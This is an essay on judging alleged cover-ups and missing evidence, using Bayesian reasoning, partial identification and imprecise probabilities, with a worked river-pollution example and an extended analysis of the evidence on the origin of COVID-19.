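A cover-up is more probable when the suspect controls the laboratory, the courts and the newspapers, because none of them can then check the suspect's account independently. The Soviet government could take the hospital records at Sverdlovsk and publish its own account without much fear that a local newspaper would contradict it.

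Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, accuses Sunstein and Vermeule of equivocating. They define a conspiracy theory as an explanation that refers to the secret machinations of powerful people. They say they will discuss only the false, harmful and unjustified ones, but then write as if all conspiracy theories were false. Coady compares this to studying bad scientific theories and calling them simply "scientific theories".

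Sunstein and Vermeule cite news reports about warrantless surveillance and secret CIA prisons to show that American secrets come out. Coady's stronger objection is to this evidence, since both programmes stayed secret for years, long enough to do a great deal of harm. More importantly, outsiders can list only exposed conspiracies. Such a list cannot show what share of conspiracies stay secret, just as a list of solved murders cannot show what share of murders go unsolved.

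Coady also mentions COINTELPRO, an FBI programme that infiltrated and disrupted political groups. It became public because activists burgled an FBI office and stole the files. This partly supports Sunstein and Vermeule, since newspapers were free to publish what the burglars had found. But the press had not discovered the programme by itself.

Coady is right that exposed plots are a biased sample, but this leaves the number of unexposed plots unknown and is no reason to assume it is large. The openness of a society still matters for particular cover-ups, because it affects how many people could have revealed the truth and what they would have risked.

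Sunstein and Vermeule also proposed that officials infiltrate groups that spread conspiracy theories, sometimes anonymously or under false names. Coady notes that recommending a secret government programme is inconsistent with their argument that government secrets seldom last. If the infiltrators were caught, their targets would have good evidence of a real conspiracy.

### Judging each theory on its merits

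Keeley's article started a long debate, which Hagen (2022) recounts in *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories*. Coady, Basham and M R. X. Dentith defend particularism, the view that people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. Their main premise is that real conspirators also hide evidence, so we can't use missing evidence or accusations of a cover-up to tell false theories from true ones. Dentith and Basham add that the history of real conspiracies can make a new accusation more credible.

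Generalists believe that conspiracy theories deserve suspicion as a class, although Boudry and Napolitano (2023) observe that hardly anyone accepts the label "generalist". In reply, Dentith and Tsapos (2024) defend the distinction between generalism and particularism in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*. *Genuine Generalism*, by Thorpe and Kallestrup, argues that the dispute as it stands is merely verbal, because each side is right given what it means by "conspiracy theory", and then tries to revive a more substantive version. Noordhof also resists strict particularism, arguing that some features count against any conspiracy theory that has them, whatever the evidence for or against it.

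For an investigator, much of this disagreement is about prior odds. The investigator can take a starting probability from the record of similar accusations, then revise it using evidence from the case. If guilty factories in earlier cases swapped samples one time in ten, 10% is a sensible starting point for this factory, but the investigator must still examine the box.

*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues that unwarranted conspiracy theories often agree with all the evidence, and that calling their assumptions unlikely is not a satisfactory objection. It objects instead that they require extra, complex assumptions that aren't needed to explain the evidence. Its example is the joke that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist, which people defend with an answer to every objection. This criticism works well for Bielefeld, but an assumption that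 is unnecessary at first can become necessary later. A White House cover-up was an extra assumption in the first days after the Watergate burglary, but two years later nobody could explain Nixon's own tapes without it.

*Contrarianism conspiracy theories and epistemic forgeries* (2025) argues that official explanations deserve the same scrutiny. It points out that people can fake the appearance of official authority well enough to mislead experts as well as the public. An investigator who trusted any document with an official letterhead would therefore be easy to fool.

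Experiments cast doubt on some critics' stronger claim that conspiracy theorists are immune to evidence. Thomas Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with an AI model that offered tailored counterevidence reduced belief by about 20%. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how such conversations work, includes some in which the model appealed to empathy or shared values instead of offering evidence. After these, one person remained 100% sure that the government and drug companies were hiding a cure for cancer, and another's belief in a cover-up of alien visits rose from 60% to 68%. These are individual conversations, but together with the earlier result they suggest that many believers will respond to evidence if someone offers it.

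### Evidence for the cover-up itself

The best support for assuming a cover-up is direct evidence of suppression. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) recommends distinguishing a "gap in evidence" from "evidence of a cover-up". In its example, missing security footage does not prove that the FBI deleted it. The distinction is sound, but a gap can still be weak evidence of a cover-up if footage goes missing more often when someone has a reason to delete it.

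Suppose the investigator finds a broken seal on the box of fish. If seals break 60% of the time when someone swaps the samples and 5% of the time otherwise, the broken seal raises the probability of F from 23% to 59%. That is higher than it was before the negative test, even though the investigator originally thought swapping improbable. An intact seal would have lowered the probability to 19%. Anyone can check the seal, and the result can strengthen or weaken the angler's suspicion.

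Warren did offer some separate support for his suspicions. He had asked officials to map Japanese-owned and Japanese-occupied land, and he argued that too much of it lay beside airfields, power lines and aircraft factories to be a coincidence. This was the right kind of evidence, but farmers of every background need flat land, water and roads, so the maps meant little without a comparison with other farmers. Warren compared a few districts in Santa Barbara County, a sample too small and selective to support a claim about the whole state.

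Anyone who proposes a cover-up should say in advance what would count against it. In the river case, the angler could agree to a genetic comparison of the laboratory's samples and the fish left on the bank. If the manager had substituted farmed fish, the two groups would probably differ. If they match, the angler should give up the claim about farmed fish. He might instead say that the manager also replaced the fish on the bank, but that is a second assumption with its own probability. If only one in ten managers who swapped the samples would also have replaced the fish on the bank, both swaps would have happened at 1% of guilty factories.

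## When a hypothesis can be neither confirmed nor refuted

The angler can test his suspicion about swapped samples only while there are still fish to compare. Once the fish on the bank have rotted and the laboratory has discarded its frozen samples, a factory discharge (F) and a natural loss of oxygen (N) explain the remaining evidence about equally well. Both would account for the photographs of dead fish, and either way the river would be clean again by now.

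F can be neither confirmed nor refuted against N when every observation anyone could still obtain is about as probable under F as under N, meaning that its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The combined ratio for all the observations must also be close to 1, because small differences accumulate. A hundred independent observations with a ratio of 1.05 each have a combined ratio of about 130, and a ratio of 19 is enough to take an investigator from even odds to 95%.

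A question is undetermined in the strictest sense when the obtainable evidence leaves the odds unchanged. It is also undetermined when the evidence shifts the odds, but not enough to confirm or refute the hypothesis. With even prior odds and a 95% standard, a question is undetermined if the combined likelihood ratio is between 1/19 and 19.

Even when the traces do not allow a choice between two hypotheses, they may still refute a third. If a vet examined some of the fish at the time and found no infection, investigators may be able to rule out disease even though they cannot choose between F and N.

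### For now or for good

The evidence an investigator can obtain may change over time. If the factory is withholding its log, it could hand the log over tomorrow, and the probability of F would go from 50% to either 95% or 5%. If the manager burned the log and no other trace survives, the probability may stay at 50% permanently. An investigator who reports only the 50% doesn't tell readers whether it is worth waiting for more evidence.

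Philosophers use the term "practical underdetermination" when current evidence does not favour one theory over its rivals, though later evidence might. The economist Charles Manski quotes a similar definition from the philosopher Turnbull in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026).

Calling a question permanently undetermined is a prediction about future archives and instruments, and such predictions can fail quickly. Derek Turner used the colour of dinosaurs as an example of a fact lost for good, and the example held for only three years. Misfiled boxes of MKULTRA records turned up four years after the CIA destroyed its files on the program. The prediction is safer when investigators can explain why no trace survives by any route. The loss of the log does not show this, because the data-processing inequality limits only traces that derive from the log. An investigator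 who closes a case as undetermined should therefore list what would reopen it, such as a copy of the log or a new test for preserved tissue.

### "Cannot be ruled out"

Officials often say that a cause "cannot be ruled out". This means only that the evidence has not refuted it. If ruling out a cause requires 95% confidence, then any cause with a probability above 5% cannot be ruled out. Many listeners take the phrase to mean that the cause is as likely as not. The Iraq Survey Group could not rule out a hidden stockpile somewhere in the country, but that was no reason to put the chance of one at 50%.

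Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves a probability unchanged. If factories like this one had caused a tenth of earlier fish deaths, F would start at 10% and stay there rather than move towards 50%. To get from "we can't tell" to "fifty-fifty", an investigator must also assume the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when nothing favours any of them. The result depends on how the investigator divides up the possibilities. F gets 50% if the list is "factory or nature", but 33% if it is "discharge, oxygen loss or disease".

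Sometimes there is no natural list of possibilities. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, or even which alternatives to count.

### Results lost by accident and results removed by choice

Suppose both causes may have killed fish in another river, and the investigator wants to know whether most of the dead fish had absorbed the factory's chemical. A laboratory tested 100 fish with a test that makes no errors. Only 60 results survive, and 30 of them show the chemical.

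If the 40 missing results disappeared for reasons unrelated to what they showed, the surviving ones are a fair sample and the best estimate is 30/60, or 50%. Statisticians call such results "missing at random", Donald Rubin's term. His definition also allows the loss to depend on things the investigator can see. For example, small fish may be more likely to go missing, as long as the loss is unrelated to the result among fish of the same size.

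If somebody may have chosen which results to remove, the investigator knows much less. Manski recommends starting with no assumption about the missing results at all:

> share with the chemical = (50% × 0.6) + (share among the missing × 0.4)

The share among the missing results could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the share for all 100 fish could be anything from 30% to 70%. This range is always as wide as the proportion of missing results, here 40%.

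Testing more fish would not narrow the range if 40% of the results were missing for unknown reasons. It would still be 40 points wide with 10,000 fish or a million. If the results were lost at random, the only error would be chance variation, which is about 8 percentage points either way for these figures and would fall below 1 point with 10,000 fish and 6,000 surviving results. Economists describe the share as partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not a single value.

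The investigator can narrow the range by making assumptions about how the results went missing:

| Assumption about the 40 missing results | Share of the 100 fish with the chemical |
|---|---|
| None | 30% to 70% |
| A freezer breakdown destroyed 25 regardless of what they would have shown; nothing is known about the other 15 | About 40% to 60% |
| Positives were at least as likely to disappear as negatives | 50% to 70% |
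| The loss had nothing to do with the results | About 50% |
| Somebody removed only positives | 70% |

Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. The third row's assumption seems a fair compromise if the factory held the results, because the factory had no obvious reason to delete evidence in its own favour. The same assumption would be a poor one if the angling club had held them.

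Knowing why each result is missing also helps, as in the second row. Worst-case ranges are often too wide to be informative, so *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (Jiang and Ding, 2018) uses this kind of information in a study of HIV prevalence in Malawi.

Combining separate sets of results can narrow the range further. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose incomplete records put their patients' chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If all three groups of patients have the same chance, it must lie in the overlap, between 50% and 60%. The first doctor's range is the narrowest but doesn't affect the overlap, because the other two set both ends. An investigator could do the same with batches of fish from different laboratories, but only if the batches came from the same population.

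The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but later thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski replies that when the range is wide, researchers should accept that they cannot draw the conclusion they wanted. This seems right for an origin investigation. A range of 30% to 70% does not establish whether most of the fish had absorbed the chemical, and a report that gave 50% would hide this.

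### Doubt about the suppressor's habits

The same problem arises when the investigator treats the suppression itself as evidence. Suppose the factory has wiped its log, and the investigator knows only enough about its habits to put the chance of this between 0.2 and 0.9 if F is true, and in the same range if N is true. The likelihood ratio could then be anywhere from 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 to 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Starting from even odds, the probability of F could end up anywhere from 18% to 82%.

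The low end of the range is possible only if the factory behaves strangely, nearly always wiping its log when innocent and seldom when guilty. Ruling out that behavior narrows the range considerably, and learning how the factory behaves when it has done nothing wrong narrows it further.

| What the investigator accepts about wiping the log | Likelihood ratio | Probability of F |
|---|---|---|
| The chance is 0.2 to 0.9 under each hypothesis | 0.22 to 4.5 | 18% to 82% |
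| The same, but wiping is at least as likely if the factory is guilty | 1 to 4.5 | 50% to 82% |
| The same, and earlier incidents put the chance at 0.7 or more if it is innocent | 1 to 1.3 | 50% to 56% |

In the first row, the upper odds are about 20 times the lower odds, and independent evidence doesn't change that factor. The angler's report that the small fish died first, which has a ratio of 4, raises the range to between 47% and just under 95%. The investigator would need independent evidence with a combined ratio of about 86 to bring the lower end to 95%. If the log had never existed and there was no wiping to interpret, a ratio of 19 would be enough.

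### One number or a range

An investigator could still report a single probability. If she considers every chance between 0.2 and 0.9 equally plausible for guilty factories, and separately does the same for innocent ones, both chances average 0.55. The ratio of these averages is 1, so F stays at 50%.

Critics object that this figure doesn't show how little evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin about which nothing is known. If the probability of heads must be a single number, it is 50% for both coins.

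Bayesians reply that the difference appears when new evidence arrives. If someone starts by treating every possible bias as equally plausible, one head raises the probability of heads on the next toss to 67% for the unknown coin, but only to 50.5% for a coin that has already landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses. Philosophers call a probability's stability under new evidence its resilience. Resilience can mislead when evidence is gone for good, because a probability that can no longer change may still rest on almost no evidence. The investigator should consider how far the probability would move if the log reappeared, however unlikely that is.

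The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2005 that a range represents the difference better. This approach, called imprecise probability, represents a person's opinion as a set of probability functions. The encyclopedia compares them to a committee. Each member applies Bayes' rule with their own figures, and the range runs from the lowest answer to the highest. The range is 18% to 82% for the wiped log and just 50% for a coin known to be fair.

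One proposed measure of how far the evidence leaves a question open is 1 minus the sum of the lowest probabilities of F and N. For the wiped log this is 1 − 0.18 − 0.18 = 0.64, and when F has a single probability instead of a range, it is 0. It does not measure how much evidence there is. If two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other, the range may be wide even though the investigator has more evidence than before.

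Ranges can also widen as evidence comes in, which philosophers call dilation. Before anyone checked the log, everyone on the committee put F at 50%. Once they learn that the factory wiped it, their answers range from 18% to 82%. If they had learned that it was intact, their answers would have ranged from 11% to 89% until somebody read it. Either discovery leaves an investigator with a vaguer opinion. That seems odd, but it is reasonable in the river case because the answer depends on the manager's habits only after the log is checked. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, argue that similar losses of opinion are rational under a much broader class of theories than those that use ranges.

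Choosing the limits is a more practical problem, because nobody can say exactly why the lowest chance of wiping the log should be 0.2 rather than 0.15. Using 0.15 would widen the range to between 14% and 86%. An investigator who avoids the choice by allowing every starting probability from 0% to 100% will never learn anything, because the range will still run from 0% to 100% after any finite likelihood ratio.

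### Acting without an answer

The main Bayesian objection to probability ranges is that a decision-maker still needs a single number. Elga considers two bets on the same claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But with a range of 18% to 82%, each bet has an expected loss at some probabilities in the range, so a person could apparently turn down both and still count as rational. Elga argues that no satisfactory rule for acting on a range avoids this kind of problem. Defenders of ranges reply that he demands too much consistency between one choice and the next.

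A regulator needs a single probability for F only for some decisions. Suppose that if F is true and nobody fits a filter to the factory's outlet, the fish will die again next summer at a cost of £3 million. A filter would prevent this, but would be useless if N is true. To minimise the expected cost, the regulator should order the filter if the probability of F is greater than the filter's price divided by £3 million. If the filter costs £400,000, the threshold is 13%. Every figure from 18% to 82% is above that, so the regulator can order the filter without choosing one. If it costs £1 million, the threshold is 33%, which falls within that range, so the committee disagrees about whether to order the filter.

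For such cases, Manski recommends minimax regret, a rule that does not require anyone to accept a hypothesis. An action's regret is how much more it costs than the best action given the truth, and the rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Ordering the £1 million filter causes a regret of £1 million if N is true and none if F is true. Not ordering it causes a regret of £2 million if F is true, because the regulator saves £1 million but the fish deaths cost £3 million. A regulator following the rule would therefore order the filter.

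In this simple form, though, the rule ignores probabilities, so it would still favour the filter if everyone agreed that F had only a 5% chance of being true. It is better suited to questions where the evidence favours neither side than to questions where there is merely less evidence than people would like.

### A probability with a note on its basis

Instead of widening the number, an investigator can add a second judgement about what it rests on. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that new relevant evidence may raise or lower a probability, but that either way "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He called this an increase in weight. If one angler reports that the small fish died first and an equally reliable angler reports that the large ones did, F is back at 50%, but the judgement has more weight than before either of them spoke. (Some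 statisticians use "weight of evidence" for the logarithm of the odds, which is a different quantity.)

There is no agreed way to measure weight in Keynes's sense, and it is unclear how a regulator should use it. An investigator who discovers that the factory kept a log and then wiped it has more evidence in that sense, but has also learned that the file is less complete than it seemed. The report should mention both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains that Keynes denied that every probability has a numerical value, so he might not have insisted on a figure for the probability either.

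US intelligence agencies use a version of this approach. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, sets the rules in *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015). The directive gives analysts seven terms for likelihood, each with a range of percentages. For example, "unlikely" means 20% to 45%, and "roughly even chance" means 45% to 55%. Analysts may separately express confidence in a judgement, based on factors such as the quantity and quality of their sources. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

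Under these rules, an analyst could report a roughly even chance that the factory killed the fish, then state in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgement is low because the factory wiped its log. The analyst should also explain how gaps in information affect the judgement and, where appropriate, identify what would change it. This covers much of what a reader needs to know about an undetermined question, but "low confidence", a label several US agencies have attached to their findings on the origin of COVID-19, does not show how far off the estimate might be. The range for the wiped log, from 18% to 82%, spans five of the seven likelihood terms.

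In a paper written in 2019 and released five years later, the National Intelligence University (2024) criticised confidence levels, which it said the rules had never defined. All agencies considered the quality of sources most important, but only some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most reports seemed to have "moderate" confidence. Policymakers were confused, partly because the same factors affect both likelihood and confidence. The paper gives the nonsensical example of an analyst who says that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, then expresses low confidence in that judgement.

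These criticisms are mostly about how agencies use the levels. Likelihood and confidence are still worth separating, but an investigator can separate them more clearly by stating what evidence is missing and how much it could change the estimate.

### Discounting the evidence that survives

Another approach adjusts the likelihood ratio to allow for missing evidence. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, discusses a murder case with strong evidence of motive, threats and opportunity but no body. He suggests raising the likelihood ratio to a power *c* between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the evidence is complete:

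> discounted ratio = (likelihood ratio)^*c*

If the surviving evidence against the factory has a ratio of 16, the probability of F is 94%. Setting *c* to 0.5 reduces the ratio to 4 and the probability to 80%, and setting it to 0.25 reduces them to 2 and 67%. Lazic admits that *c* may be difficult to choose, and he offers the formula as one possible method, not necessarily the best.

Losing a record does not automatically weaken the surviving evidence. Given the angler's report, F is 80% likely whether or not a log ever existed. The log might have supported F or counted against it, so its loss is no reason to lower that figure.

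Discounting can reward suppression. It always moves the probability back towards the starting point, so a guilty factory that destroyed its log would benefit both from the loss of the log and from the investigator discounting the angler's evidence. A discount makes more sense when the surviving evidence is unreliable or an interested party selected it. Even then, it is better to work out how the party chose it, as with the best balls from an urn. In the murder case, the worry is that the supposed victim may be alive, and the court could treat that as a separate hypothesis.

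Urbaniak (2017), in *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding*, treats a story's completeness separately from its probability. On his account, a prosecutor's story has missing evidence if, given the story and the evidence already before the court, at least one further item should very probably be in evidence but is not. His example is a drunk-driving case without a breath test. A story with such a gap cannot meet his standard for the best accusation, however probable it is.

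If the angler accuses the factory of releasing the chemical and recording the release, the missing log is a gap in his case. He could explain it by adding that the manager wiped the log. But this assumes a cover-up, which makes his story less probable unless there is evidence that the manager did so.

### Suspending judgement

The investigator may instead decline to answer. Someone who has suspended judgement might reasonably refuse to bet at all, whereas a person with a single probability, even 50%, always has a reason to accept at least one side of a bet or is indifferent between them, whatever the odds. Some Bayesians nevertheless treat a probability of 50% as a way of declining to answer, since it favours neither side.

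Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of Judgment Is a Question-Directed Attitude*, argues that people suspend judgement about a question, not about each of its possible answers. Someone can suspend judgement about what the Earth's core is made of without being able to name every substance it might contain. This is useful in an origin investigation, where the true cause may be one that nobody has considered. Splitting the probability between F and N leaves none for such a cause.

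Friedman also compares suspending judgement to curiosity. It involves at least a mild interest in finding the answer, though not an active search. She therefore denies that it is normally what remains after an inquiry fails. The philosopher Matthew McGrath objects that people can suspend judgement while deliberately putting a question out of their minds. For instance, someone deciding whether to dismiss an employee might do this to avoid prejudging the matter before better evidence arrives next week. Friedman replies that someone who has lost all interest in a question is no longer suspending judgement and simply has no view.

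Other critics point to people who are agnostic about a question because they think it can't be answered, and so don't intend to pursue it. McGrath's *Being neutral* separates agnosticism from inquiry and suspension. That distinction fits the difference between a log the factory is withholding, for which it makes sense to put off judgement, and a log that no longer exists in any form. *The Attitude of Agnosticism* describes agnosticism as the appropriate response when the evidence, competently considered, can't establish whether a claim is true or false.

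Suspending judgement has two drawbacks. It can lose information, because an investigator who is 80% confident in a hypothesis but declines to answer sounds the same as one who is 50% confident. It also doesn't let a regulator avoid deciding about the filter, because waiting another year means leaving the factory without one.

Most accounts of suspended judgement treat it as incompatible with belief, which makes both problems hard to avoid. *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance* (2026) drops that assumption. On this view, the investigator can believe that the factory probably killed the fish and still decline to accept that as a finding. She could report that the cause is undetermined, and add that, given the wiped log and the angler's evidence, the probability of F is between 47% and just under 95%. That is too low for a fine under a 95% standard, but the whole range is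 above 33%, so the regulator can order the £1 million filter.

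## The origin of COVID-19: two hypotheses and two sets of missing evidence

The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in the Chinese city of Wuhan in December 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic killed at least 20 million people. In June 2025 the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), a group of scientists that advises WHO, judged one explanation for the origin of COVID-19 the best supported but did not accept it as established. SAGO set out its reasoning in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025).

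SAGO concentrated on two hypotheses. One is spillover, in which the virus passed from bats to people, either directly or through another species. The other is a laboratory accident, in which a researcher caught the virus in the laboratory or while collecting samples in the field. The group found no good evidence that the virus arrived on imported frozen food or that someone engineered it.

SAGO concluded that the available evidence best supports spillover. It could neither rule out nor prove a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the records needed to assess one. When WHO (2025) published the report, its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table".

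Others have been less cautious. The University of Sydney's *covid conspiracies hamper our ability to prevent next pandemic* (2025), written by virologists, lists SAGO's report among studies that found the virus "was not the result of a lab leak", though SAGO did not reach that conclusion. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin.

Evidence from a market can favour spillover even when most of the evidence about a laboratory accident is unavailable, as long as the market evidence would be less probable after an accident than after spillover. It can therefore be fair to call spillover the best supported hypothesis. But the laboratory's files could still change the odds a great deal, so SAGO's verdict has less weight, in Keynes's sense, than it would have with them.

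The group was not unanimous either. Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors, a fourth member resigned two weeks before publication, and one author objected to evaluating a laboratory accident at all.

### No infected animal

Many of the first known patients had worked at or visited the Huanan Seafood Market, which also sold live wild animals. Officials closed it on 1 January 2020 and disinfected it. Over the next three months they took 457 samples from animals in and around the market and 923 from stalls, equipment and drains. All the animal samples tested negative for the virus, while 73 of the others tested positive.

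How much the negative results count against spillover depends on which animals officials tested. A survey of the market between May 2017 and November 2019 had found 38 species on sale alive. They included raccoon dogs, red foxes, mink and masked palm civets, all of which can catch the virus. SAGO names a dozen kinds of animal among those tested, but none of these four species. The live animals it names were rats, mice and stray weasels, cats and dogs, and the rest were carcasses of animals such as sheep, badgers, bamboo rats and rabbits. SAGO thinks many of the market's animals had probably gone before anyone could sample them.

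If these tests had a 5% chance of finding an infected animal after a spillover at the market, the negative results lower the probability of such a spillover from 50% to 49%.

Officials sampled animals better when SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, passed from animals to people for a second time in late 2003. In Guangdong province, they swabbed 18 animals during a cull at the Xinyuan market, and 14 tested positive. If somebody had swabbed 18 raccoon dogs at the Huanan market in December 2019 and all had tested negative, that would have been good evidence that raccoon dogs there were not infected.

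Infected people also leave virus on surfaces, so the 73 positive samples don't establish that it came from animals. Researchers outside China later found genetic material from raccoon dogs, bamboo rats and civets at the stalls, some of it in swabs that also contained the virus. SAGO considers this the most compelling evidence of a possible spillover. It shows that susceptible animals were at the market around the time the outbreak began, but a swab can't show whether an animal was infected or a sick stallholder had touched its cage. Genetic analyses also suggest that the virus entered humans at least twice, which would be less surprising if the market was full of infected animals than if it required two separate laboratory accidents.

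Investigators could have looked for the virus further up the supply chain. The market bought wildlife from farms in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, and in nine other provinces. SAGO has received no precise figures on which species came from where, and nobody has published results from those farms.

China has reported many other negative tests. In January 2022 its scientists told SAGO that they had tested 32,479 animal samples from 18 provinces and found no trace of the virus, but they gave few details of how they chose the animals or where the farms were. A published study of 1,941 game animals included only 95 raccoon dogs. Most of the animals were wild rather than farmed, and the researchers collected the samples after February 2020. As with the 55 tests on fish from the same riverbank, a large number of negatives adds little evidence if the same flaw could have made all the tests miss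 the virus.

Even a well-targeted search of farms can fail to find infected animals. Between January and September 2004, investigators visited civet breeders in 12 provinces that had supplied the Xinyuan market. All 1,107 of their samples were negative, although scientists agree that SARS came from animals.

SAGO also suspects that the Chinese results include too few infected animals. By October 2023 the World Organisation for Animal Health had recorded 775 outbreaks of the COVID-19 virus in animals, in 36 countries. People had infected mink, deer, cats and many other species. SAGO thinks it unlikely that this never happened in China, apart from some hamsters in Hong Kong. If Chinese laboratories missed or did not report those infections, they could have done the same with earlier ones. Comparing China's results with those of other countries is a sensible way to check a search whose methods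 are secret, though it works less well for the samples from before 2022, when strict controls kept human infections in China rare.

### Would the evidence have surfaced by now?

The White House page argues that if there were evidence of a natural origin, it would already have surfaced. This form of argument is legitimate under the risk principle, because years without finding an infected animal must count against spillover if there was a fair chance of finding one.

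Earlier outbreaks only partly support it. In June 2021 Anthony Fauci, who then led the US government's infectious disease institute, discussed the question with intelligence officials. Their notes appear in ODNI's *Expert Meeting Rapid Response for Assessment of Data Needs for 2019-nCoV* (2026). Fauci reminded them that investigators found animals carrying SARS within four months but took 12 years to trace the virus to bats, and that nobody has yet identified the source of Ebola.

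Fauci was an interested party because US health agencies had funded coronavirus research involving a laboratory in Wuhan. But anyone can check those dates without relying on his honesty.

The four months it took to find SARS in animals favour the White House's argument, because years have passed since COVID-19 emerged. But investigators found SARS so quickly because they tested live animals from the markets. Fauci told the officials that China had made a mistake by "cleaning" the Huanan market before looking carefully, and that the source might have been a single animal. Stephens's example of the person who stays in bed shows that time can pass without anyone searching.

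To use invented figures, suppose the probability of spillover starts at 50%, and a thorough search of the market and its suppliers would have had an 80% chance of finding an infected animal if spillover had occurred. If such a search certainly took place and its results were public, finding nothing would lower the probability of spillover to 17%. If there is only a 15% chance that anyone made such a search and would have published a positive result, the chance that we would know of an infected animal is 12%, and the lack of a reported one lowers the probability of spillover only to 47%. The White House's argument depends on something like the first assumption, but SAGO's account of the missing farm data makes the second far more plausible.

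The argument that the truth would have come out by now also applies to a laboratory accident. The US government has had a strong motive to find evidence of one and large intelligence agencies to look for it. In 2023 those agencies reported that they had no direct evidence that an accident had happened or that any laboratory in Wuhan had the virus before the pandemic. This may be only weak evidence against an accident, because a researcher with a mild infection might never have known about it, and there would then have been no secret to leak.

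### No virus in the laboratory's records

The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses. Its representatives told an international team in 2021 that staff had followed the proper safety procedures, but the team did not physically inspect the institute. WHO later asked China for audits, staff health records and other documents from the institute and from a laboratory run by the city's disease control centre. China refused and proposed that investigators look at laboratories in other countries instead.

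The institute's assurances therefore report an absence that outsiders cannot verify. They resemble the factory's report of its own negative test, except that outsiders do not know whether anyone at the institute ran a test. If the institute would have given the same assurances after an accident, their likelihood ratio is 1.

The US agencies' failure to find evidence carries somewhat more weight, because they had no reason to protect the institute. But outsiders cannot tell how good the agencies' sources were. WHO asked for the underlying material and did not receive it.

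The institute's publications from before the pandemic are more useful, because nobody then had a reason to hide the origin of COVID-19. Among the viruses the institute is known to have held, the closest relative of SARS-CoV-2 came from a bat sampled in 2013. The two genomes are only 96.1% identical, so the bat virus is too distant to be the source. US intelligence analysts expect the immediate ancestor to be more than 99% similar.

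The institute could still have had a closer, unpublished virus. It published part of the 2013 virus's genetic sequence in 2016 and the full sequence only in January 2020. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that a virus collected in 2018 might well have been unpublished at the end of 2019. If there was a 60% chance that the institute would have published such a virus by then, its absence from the literature lowers the probability of a laboratory accident from 50% to 29%. If the chance was 20%, the probability of an accident falls only to 44%.

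These figures apply only to an accident with a virus in the institute's collection. SAGO's hypothesis also covers the possibility that a researcher caught the virus in a cave and carried it home. Such an infection would leave no sample in the institute's freezers, so even a complete inventory could not rule it out.

Several of the institute's researchers also reportedly fell ill in autumn 2019. Their symptoms fitted either COVID-19 or an ordinary seasonal illness, and a few people in any large workplace are ill in November. Unless the illnesses were unusual, they hardly change the odds of either hypothesis. Fauci rightly asked the intelligence officials what the researchers' medical records showed, whether anyone had their blood, and whether the United States had asked China. A review by the virologist Edward Holmes cites private communications that one of the researchers later tested negative,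 but outsiders cannot check that either.

Neither hypothesis requires a cover-up, because an accident can go unnoticed and an ordinary disinfection can remove every infected animal. People who favour an accident may still be tempted to say that the institute erased its records of the virus, and people who favour spillover may be tempted to say that officials removed the infected animals and suppressed results from the farms.

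### Patient samples and missing sequences

The virus's genetic code changes slightly as it spreads, so early samples from patients can help show where and when an outbreak began. Researchers uploaded 508 sequences from people infected in January and February 2020 to a Chinese database. WHO has asked the database for these sequences, but it has not released them.

In 2021 the biologist Jesse Bloom reported that the US National Institutes of Health had deleted other early sequences from its archive at the request of the Chinese researchers who had submitted them. Bloom found copies of the files on a cloud server and reconstructed partial sequences of 13 early viruses. He concluded that the samples from the Huanan market did not fully represent the viruses circulating in Wuhan at the time.

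The deletion looked suspicious, but the researchers had already listed the important mutations in a published paper, which makes it less likely that they were trying to hide them. The recovered sequences are also weak evidence about the cause of the outbreak, because a virus already spreading elsewhere in the city might have come from a laboratory, another market or a farm worker. The 508 sequences probably have the same limitation. They might show that the outbreak did not start at the market, but they are less likely to show what started it.

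### What China's secrecy reveals

Suppressing evidence is a sign of guilt only if the party doing it knows the truth, would have a reason to disclose it if innocent, and is not habitually secretive. All three conditions are doubtful in China's case.

In 2021 the US intelligence agencies agreed that Chinese officials had not known about the virus before the outbreak. According to SAGO's summary, they also judged that China refused to cooperate partly because its government was itself unsure where an investigation could lead and was frustrated at political pressure from abroad. A government that doesn't know the answer may block an inquiry for fear of what it will find. The laboratory's staff may know more than the government does, but outsiders have seen mainly the government's decisions.

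Spillover would also embarrass China. Chinese law prohibits the wildlife trade in such markets, so officials might have to explain why they tolerated it. The government's white paper of April 2025 says that the infection came from abroad on frozen products and that the work on origins in China is finished. China therefore has an interest in an answer other than SAGO's two main hypotheses.
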